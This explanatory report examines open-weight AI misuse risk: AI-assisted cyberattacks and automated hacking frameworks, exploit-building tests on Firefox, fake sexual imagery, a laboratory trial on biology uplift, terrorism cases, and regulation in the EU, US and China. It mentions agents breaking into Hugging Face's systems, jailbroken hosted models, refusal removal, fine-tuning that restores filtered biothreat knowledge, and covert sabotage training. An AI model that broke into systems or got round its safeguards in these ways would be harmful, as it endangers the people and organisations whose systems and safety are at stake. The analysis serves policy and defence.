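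Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. If an attacker reached even one Firefox user in a thousand before the update arrived, the computing would cost half a cent per victim. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole project, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment, so a first attack would cost a newcomer more than $1,000. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome without success, but they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models.

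### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and wide use makes it more likely that someone well-meaning finds a flaw before an attacker does. The Firefox researchers told Mozilla, the browser's developer, about a previously unknown flaw that their most recent attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in the version released on 27 October. The fix protected everyone who installed the update. Fixes to shared software spread as widely as its flaws, provided that somebody still maintains it.

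The capability lag helps defenders most when they use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. AISI has used leading models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. However, attackers can still exploit any vulnerability that remains unfixed when open models catch up.

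Open models have advantages for defence. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to an outside company, and the developer can't withdraw it or change how it behaves. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

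Papadatos considers that argument overstated, because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its defences in a week, as a ransomware gang can change its tactics. This seems right for organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which will be slow to benefit from better defensive tools however widely available they are. It is less true of browser developers, since Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Even so, GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build each of its attacks.

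## What harm have people done with AI so far, and how much did AI add?

People have used AI to break into computer networks, make sexual images of real people without their consent, and get advice on building bombs. AI clearly made the images easier to produce. It also seems to have increased the number of cyberattacks since September 2026, mainly by making familiar methods faster and cheaper. In the known terrorism cases, it is hard to tell whether AI changed the outcome. In biology, the best evidence is an experiment in which models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help.

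### Marginal risk

A crime committed with AI might have happened without it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that criminals used AI in 300 serious cyberattacks on a country last year. If 250 of those would have happened anyway and done the same damage, AI added only 50 attacks. Investigators can count the 300, but to work out the 50 they would have to estimate what the criminals would have done without AI.

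Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added harm "marginal risk". They ask how much open-weight models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The answer depends on which alternative the open model is compared with. One that writes convincing scam emails may help a criminal much more than a web search would, but no more than a jailbroken hosted model would.

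They propose six steps for judging a claimed threat and work through two examples, which the table summarises as they stood in February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do this, and how? | Hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
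| How much happens without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| What defences exist? | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites take images down, but the software is everywhere |
| What do open models add? | No known case of successful misuse | Models tuned to one person's appearance, which non-experts can use |
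| How easily can defenders respond? | They can use the same models to find and fix flaws | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| What is assumed or uncertain? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Laws may not work on anonymous or encrypted services |
| **Marginal risk** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Those six didn't show by themselves that open models had added risk, though their findings could still be correct. The method leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, and it can't assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

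The first column is now out of date. In 2024 there was no known case of an attacker using an open model to find software flaws, but by autumn 2026 open models could build working attacks on a web browser.

### Cyberattacks since September 2026

The rise in attacks is recent. Software companies had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported still no sign of a comparable rise in attacks.

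US agencies had already warned in August that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which energy and water companies use to run pumps and monitor equipment. The agencies called this an active threat, but the activity they described was mostly preparation. The hackers were looking for controllers exposed to the internet and developing their tools (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

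On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It was mainly concerned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Their developers made them for security testing, but attackers now use them too. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

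The FBI issued a similar warning on 5 December. It said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI didn't say which US agencies the hackers had targeted or who was responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

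The FBI's advice includes containing attacks automatically but requiring a person to approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). People still choose the targets and supervise these "largely automated" attacks (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI*).

The size of the rise is unclear, because the FBI gave no count of incidents and "a marked rise" is vague. The NCSC says that these programs are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, so the number of attacks that defenders notice may have grown faster than the number that succeed. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so some AI-assisted attacks probably go uncounted.

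### Old methods, more often

According to the NCSC, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and the tools that the AI agents use offer only what a typical attacker could already get. It also says that standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This might suggest that AI has added very little.

But AI can help an attacker do much more harm without teaching them anything new. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a criminal group can attack 20 companies a year and gets into one. If it uses AI to automate its attacks and targets 500 companies with the same success rate, it gets into 25. We would miss those 24 extra victims if we looked only at what the group can do to a single company.

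The NCSC says the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. In minutes, they can find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might have gone unnoticed for years. This is what the agency expected in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which says AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

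In most of the reported attacks the model is unknown, so it is hard to say how much difference better guardrails on hosted models would have made. The NCSC mentions "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", so some attackers use open-weight models and others use hosted ones through someone else's account, but it doesn't say how many use each. The hacker known as Trim, who built a hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models, is a clear example of misuse of a hosted model.

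Controlling the attack software doesn't seem to have worked either. Artex came out in July as a free tool, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the tool had left GitHub, which shows that people kept installing it. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

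### Black October

"Black October" refers to a series of disclosures of critical software flaws in October 2026, including one called PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and manage code. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise. A chart in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) shows the number of known vulnerabilities rising exponentially.

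But a flaw can be disclosed without being used in an attack. If a defender finds it first and releases a fix, the disclosure may have prevented harm. AI also helps defenders find flaws, so a growing number of disclosures could mean that software is getting safer, at least once users install the fixes.

Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were struggling with their workload. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert considers the Binance incident weak evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could hack.

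### From a working exploit to a real attack

In a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, which is the clearest evidence of what an open-weight model can now contribute. Ament and colleagues designed the test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker and gave the model 48 hours for each version. They add that Anthropic has shown its closed model Mythos can do something similar with Windows, whose source code isn't public.

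But the researchers worked in an offline environment they had built, and nobody lost any data. A criminal would still have had to put a malicious page online and get Firefox users to visit it before they installed the update. The criminal would then have had to turn the stolen files and passwords into money, or into access to something more valuable, without getting caught.

These remaining steps would probably stop many novices, but they are a much smaller obstacle to a criminal group that already runs scam websites and sells stolen passwords. Groups like this gain the most when the technical work becomes easier. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

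### Sexual images

People made fake sexual images of others long before modern AI. Photoshop has existed for decades, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on the messaging app Telegram that used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

With open-weight image models, someone can fine-tune a model to produce images of a particular person and then share it with people who have no technical skill. Kapoor and colleagues describe the number of images made this way as vast and cite several incidents that caused clear harm. Some people also use such images for extortion.

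The difference between open and hosted models matters more here than in the other three areas. Users can easily get around the blocks on a downloaded image model, and many need so little computing power that they run on an iPhone or MacBook.

Models are also easy to find. On 26 May 2026, Hugging Face listed 100,333 models that turn text into images, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Most presumably have harmless uses, but someone who wants to abuse one has many to choose from.

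The same technology can produce sexual images of children. Kapoor and colleagues warn that these images could overwhelm the police. Investigators may have to establish whether an image shows a real child in danger, which takes time even when the child doesn't exist.

The marginal risk from AI-generated abusive images is high mainly because the user has to do little else to cause harm. An image can harm its victim as soon as somebody shares it, while a hacker still has to get into a network and someone making a biological weapon still needs a laboratory.

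In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models. It is probably even harder now, because the old models still work and much better ones have been released since. The researchers do think that authorities can act against models tuned specifically for abuse, and that websites can take the images down. One non-profit already coordinates the removal of known images across several platforms.

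### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Many warnings about AI and biology rely on tests in which models answer written questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead measured what novices could do in a real laboratory. They describe the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are one of the main guardrails.

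The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial makes cells glow green. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main result was the share who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

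| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people completed all three tasks and chance could easily have hidden a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

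Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

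The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, the people with AI grew less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

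### Why the trial can't settle today's risk

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the participants back. Hong and colleagues say that specialised biology tools released since the trial make far fewer errors with genetic sequences. People are also getting more practice with AI, and developers can connect models to laboratory equipment. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

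The trial doesn't show that open-weight models are safe either. Open models trail closed ones by months, so the best open models of late 2026 are probably more capable than the hosted models in the trial.

The trial also differed from a real attempt in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But an attacker could study at home, ask people for help and keep trying for longer than eight weeks. The trial tested only novices. Someone with scientific training could recognise a wrong answer and might gain much more from the same model.

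The trial is good evidence that a model can score high on a written biology test without making a novice competent in the laboratory. It is weak evidence about how much a model released in November 2026 would help a novice, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial of such a model.

### Terrorism

Police described the Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing of January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. In February 2026, a school shooter in Canada allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack. CSIS describes a third case, a November 2025 bombing in Delhi in which the main suspect, who was linked to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making an explosive device, according to the charges.

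All three cases involve a hosted model, but this may reflect what evidence is available more than what terrorists prefer. A provider can give the police its records of a conversation, but if someone used a downloaded model, investigators may never learn that AI was involved.

Organised groups also use AI, though most reports don't identify the models. The Islamic State has given its supporters a guide to AI tools and trained some of them in person. Its members have asked AI for help with bombs, but have mostly used it for propaganda. Its branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region has used AI-generated newsreaders to present videos about attacks. A study of Boko Haram, an extremist group in Nigeria, found that the group used AI to plan attacks and fix weapons.

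These cases show that terrorists use AI, but not how much it helped them. The Delhi suspect also had YouTube videos, so to estimate what ChatGPT added, we would need to know whether it supplied something the videos didn't or corrected a mistake that would have stopped the attack. The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark compared models with a web search, but it tested only answers, not whether they helped anyone carry out an attack.

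CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups tend to avoid untested methods, because a failed attack can expose the whole network, and guns and bombs already work. Many attacks fail because the attackers are inexperienced or panic, which AI can't easily fix. CSIS therefore expects AI to make the least capable attackers modestly more capable. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, also reject both panic and complacency, but they think AI could be especially useful to scattered groups and lone attackers because it makes planning easier.

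The Breaking Defense article treats conventional attacks as the greater concern. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which it says killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning. If AI supplied these, it argues, many small attacks could become large ones. The comparison shows that knowledge can make an attack deadlier, but also that determined people could find this information without AI, since the Oklahoma City bombers got their knowledge from military training and books in the 1990s.

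The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) looks at more sophisticated attacks. In it, Stephen Casper, who led the study of open-weight safeguards discussed earlier, and his colleagues make nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack might happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. Here the causes are mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments.

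The title implies that no attack so far counts as major in their sense. They wrote the predictions so that events could prove them wrong, which is useful because after an attack, people on every side will be tempted to say they predicted it. Their paper and the Breaking Defense article don't directly contradict each other, because a conventional attack with some help from AI may be the most likely kind, while a biological one could kill far more people.

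### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

When Anthropic announced its hacking model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such abilities spread. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that this was wrong, because GLM-5.3 had already reached the same level of ability and its weights had been public for more than a month with little sign of serious harm. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, Lambert wrote, there would have been more cyberattacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert expected "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

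On 30 October, after the disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert, who is not a cybersecurity expert, conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it works. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse, such as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written in April that releasing Mythos would cause chaos. Lambert noted that the chaos had so far been confined to companies that run large digital products, though this could change.

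Some critics told Lambert that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. The quotations Lambert collected partly support them. Wiblin did use the word "disaster", but Anthropic's warning was vaguer and Mowshowitz's was milder. Lambert answered that what matters is how the public and the government understood the warnings. This is a reasonable complaint about risk communication, but it doesn't show that the more careful predictions were wrong.

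Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that the model also helps defenders. This doesn't quite contradict Lambert, who also expected more attacks but was describing damage rather than ability. The NCSC made a similar judgement about ability on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

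Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is more pessimistic, at least about the near future. He argues that attackers can already let AI work freely, while automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could accidentally shut down its own systems.

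### Problems with the comparison

There are two reasons to doubt Lambert's assumption that the release of GLM-5.3 in August shows what would have happened if Mythos had become public in April.

GLM-5.3 may have been less capable than Mythos Preview. Barry estimates that it was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Counting back from its release, that would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If he is right, a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence about Mythos than Lambert assumed.

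In the meantime, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had also been finding flaws in critical software. If the weights had become public in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had fixed them. By August, the same search would have found less. The world may have coped with GLM-5.3 partly because Anthropic had kept Mythos restricted.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK's simulated networks, is a better test. But by early December its weights had been public for only a month, which is much too short to draw a conclusion.

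### What would settle the dispute?

The most useful evidence would be a count of successful attacks that records the model involved, collected in the same way before and after each major open release. Attacks should jump within a few months of a stronger open model's release if open releases transform the risk, and keep rising without a jump if Lambert is right. Even a clear jump would be hard to interpret at the moment, because Artex came out in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and either or both could have caused the rise that began in September.

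Measuring damage would be more informative than counting attacks, because ten thousand failed break-ins could matter less than one that cuts off a city's water. Records of money lost and of how long hospitals, power companies and other essential services were down would show whether AI is causing a new kind of harm or mainly creating more work for security staff.

It would also help to know how often attackers use previously unreported flaws. So far, the NCSC has seen them use only known flaws, which fits Lambert's view and gives organisations a good chance of protecting themselves. Standard precautions would work much less well if attackers began to use large numbers of unknown flaws found by open models.

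NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports that the agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, so by late 2028. Such attacks alone would not refute Lambert's view, because an acceleration would produce them too. Repeated or lasting failures of essential services would be much stronger evidence against it.

The question about April 2026 may be easier to answer than the one about the future, because Anthropic and its partners could publish how many of the vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview were exploitable, how serious they were and when developers fixed them. An accidental release would probably have been an expensive nuisance if most were minor or hard to exploit, but it could have been far worse if hundreds gave access to widely used systems and stayed unfixed until the summer.

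## Should release and publication be restricted, and can law do it?

Governments can probably delay the release of a dangerous open-weight model if its developer does business in their jurisdiction. They can't retrieve models that are already public, or stop developers in other countries from publishing new ones. The European Union, the United States and China all leave companies largely free to publish weights, though the EU imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models. People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether governments should restrict releases.

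### The case for open release

In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American technology companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese AI systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it sells the chips that run them and has arranged to buy Hugging Face. The argument is still plausible if a government restricts only its own companies. However, it concerns who supplies open models and does little to show whether a particular model is safe to release.

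Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims. Most of what researchers know about removing refusals and filtering training data comes from experiments on models they could download. A developer could instead give selected researchers private access to the weights, but it might turn down those most likely to embarrass it.

But having the weights doesn't make a model easy to check. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that a developer could secretly train a model to write insecure code only for certain customers. Such sabotage is hard to detect even when the training data are public. Rescorla concludes that Western countries need more open models from developers they trust, because people will use open models anyway and because organisations with confidential data have good reasons to run a model on their own machines.

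Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to defend itself in July after the guardrails on American models hindered its efforts. This is a real example of the defence argument. Providers can register trusted security teams in advance, but an organisation that hasn't applied can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack.

The benefits of open-weight models are hard to quantify. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy. They cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. Open-weight AI may have a similar effect, but unlike ordinary open-source software, it can advise users on how to commit a crime.

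### The case against

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to object to open weights mainly because of intellectual property theft, but now emphasises safety.

The critics' best argument is that release is irreversible, so if an open model turns out to be dangerous, the danger lasts until defences catch up.

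Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an open model would bring $1 billion of benefits a month if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that it is dangerous in a way the tests missed, in which case it would do net harm of $2 billion a month for five years, or $120 billion in total. Suppose also that six months of hosted use would reveal the danger. Waiting costs 0.95 × $6 billion = $5.7 billion in lost benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × $120 billion = $6 billion, so it is slightly better than immediate release. If the chance of danger were only 1%, waiting would avoid an expected loss of just $1.2 billion, and immediate release would be clearly better.

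This calculation assumes that attackers have no good alternative. If they can already download an equally dangerous model, most of the $120 billion of harm will happen whether or not the developer waits. Rescorla argues that criminals will have no real trouble getting existing models, especially if only some countries restrict them, and so recommends concentrating on the consequences of misuse.

That argument is convincing for abilities that open models already have, but much less so for new ones. A criminal can ignore a ban on a model already on thousands of computers, but can't download one that nobody has released. Restricting new releases could therefore give defenders some months to prepare, until another developer publishes a model with the same ability.

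### Tying release to measured capability

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Developers would test each model against specific threats, and the conditions for release would become stricter as the model's dangerous abilities increase. Most models could stay open. Above a certain threshold, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as approved scientists get medical records from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Models already released would not necessarily have to be withdrawn, but some future models might never become public.

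Each developer sets its own threshold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point out that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models for extra safety testing in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of the gpt-oss release, without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds and methods, so that a cautious company's work isn't wasted when a competitor is less careful. A fixed threshold would also prevent developers from justifying a long series of releases by arguing that each is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

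The proposal has weaknesses. Meta tried verified access in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them online within about a week. Anyone who receives the weights can leak them, so a sandbox is much safer than a restricted download. Tests before release can also miss abilities that people later bring out with better tools. Özcan and colleagues hoped that technical safeguards such as TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, would make more releases possible, but these safeguards have done badly since.

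Even so, tying release to capability seems better than either extreme. It leaves most models open and concentrates restrictions on new abilities, where they can still make a difference. But it gains little time unless most leading developers take part.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this middle position. It applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even if the company is foreign and charges nothing. Article 53 requires the company to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

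Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. If a company publishes the weights, the design and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to supply the documentation. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary. Article 54 also exempts a foreign company with such a model from appointing a representative in the EU. According to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify for these exemptions.

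The exemptions do not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which is presumed under Article 51 when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must then notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents.

A rough estimate shows what this threshold can miss. Training takes about six calculations for each weight in use and each token of training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

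6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is only a third of the threshold, even though DeepSeek considered the model comparable to the leading closed models of its time. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users, but then it has to make the case itself.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of systemic-risk models should have safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. Refusal training can't meet that standard in an open model because someone can remove the refusals, so the developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because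 developers can hardly monitor an open model afterwards.

### Who is responsible for an altered model?

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. This exempts small businesses that adapt a model for their customers, but also almost everyone who removes guardrails.

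The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which put filtered-out knowledge about biological threats back into a model, used 305 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. If computing is proportional to the number of tokens, the attack took about 0.06% as much as the original training. The attacker would count as a provider under this rule only if the attack were 600 times larger. An attacker who isn't a provider wouldn't have to test the model or report incidents, but could still break criminal law by using it.

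The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released, though it has no control over altered copies. Some developers exclude the EU in their licences. The guidelines then make a business responsible for the model if it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the company to reduce the model's risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or order the company to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

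These are serious powers over a company with customers in Europe, but an order to withdraw an open model would remove only the official download. The Commission has much more influence before release, when a company can still decide to test the model further or keep it on its own servers.

### The United States

US federal policy favours open weights. America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, encourages companies to develop open-weight models. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which creates a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

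The order states that this part of it does not authorise a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. In practice, developers may feel they have little choice but to undergo the review. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and some industry representatives told reporters that skipping it would be risky. The government has not published the detailed framework, so outsiders can't check which models it covers.

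In August, officials told the leading AI companies that the framework would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the framework, reports that American open-weight models are exempt for now but may need review if their abilities improve sharply.

The exemption probably makes little difference today, because the best American open models are months behind the closed ones. But it is backwards in principle, because with open models, unlike closed ones, a review before release is the last chance to prevent a danger from spreading.

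The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, tells defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect leading American models from "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The partners may share intelligence about threats, test defences together and help vet staff. The memorandum doesn't require companies to do anything, and it doesn't ban distillation.

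The same memorandum directs agencies to adapt both commercial and open-source AI, and to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval. An open-weight model on a military computer easily meets this requirement. The military therefore has reason to value the lack of developer control that also makes guardrails unenforceable.

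Some states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but it doesn't forbid their release. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

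### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exclude research that doesn't provide a service to the public in China, so they don't clearly cover a company that only posts model weights for people abroad to download. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

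President Xi Jinping has supported open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that the government might later limit releases to protect China's strategic interests. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so any such limits were not yet preventing the release of China's strongest open models.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Moonshot went further by trying to filter hacking out of its training data, but it could drop the practice for its next model.

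The table compares what the main rules mean for a company that wants to publish a model's weights.

| Rules | When they apply | What the company must do | Can officials stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models supplied in the EU, with stricter duties for systemic risk | Publish a data summary and follow a copyright policy; for systemic risk, also test the model and reduce risks | Yes, within the EU |
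| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing, because the review is voluntary and reportedly exempts American open models | No |
| California | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan, and report incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| China's generative AI rules | Services for the public in China | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could influence opinion | They can stop the service in China |

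### Copies abroad and licences that criminals ignore

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and American or European law can reach their developers only if those developers want something from American or European markets. As of October 2026, the US had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach based on technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors. Limits on purchases can protect government systems from an untrustworthy model, but they don't stop criminals in the US from downloading it.

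Export controls have a similar problem. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the advanced chips needed to train and run large models, since smuggling them requires moving physical goods rather than copying a file.

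Developers can also restrict use through a licence. Hugging Face promotes Responsible AI Licences, which let people use and share a model but forbid certain harmful uses. A licence works reasonably well against a company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is nearly useless against an anonymous criminal who is already risking prison and won't worry about breach of contract. States can ignore licences too. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

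### What can hosting platforms do?

Few sites host thousands of large models for free, so platforms such as Hugging Face have more practical control over access to them than most governments do. The strongest open models are also very large files that are awkward to share without a good host, so removing one from a platform makes it slower to download as well as harder to find.

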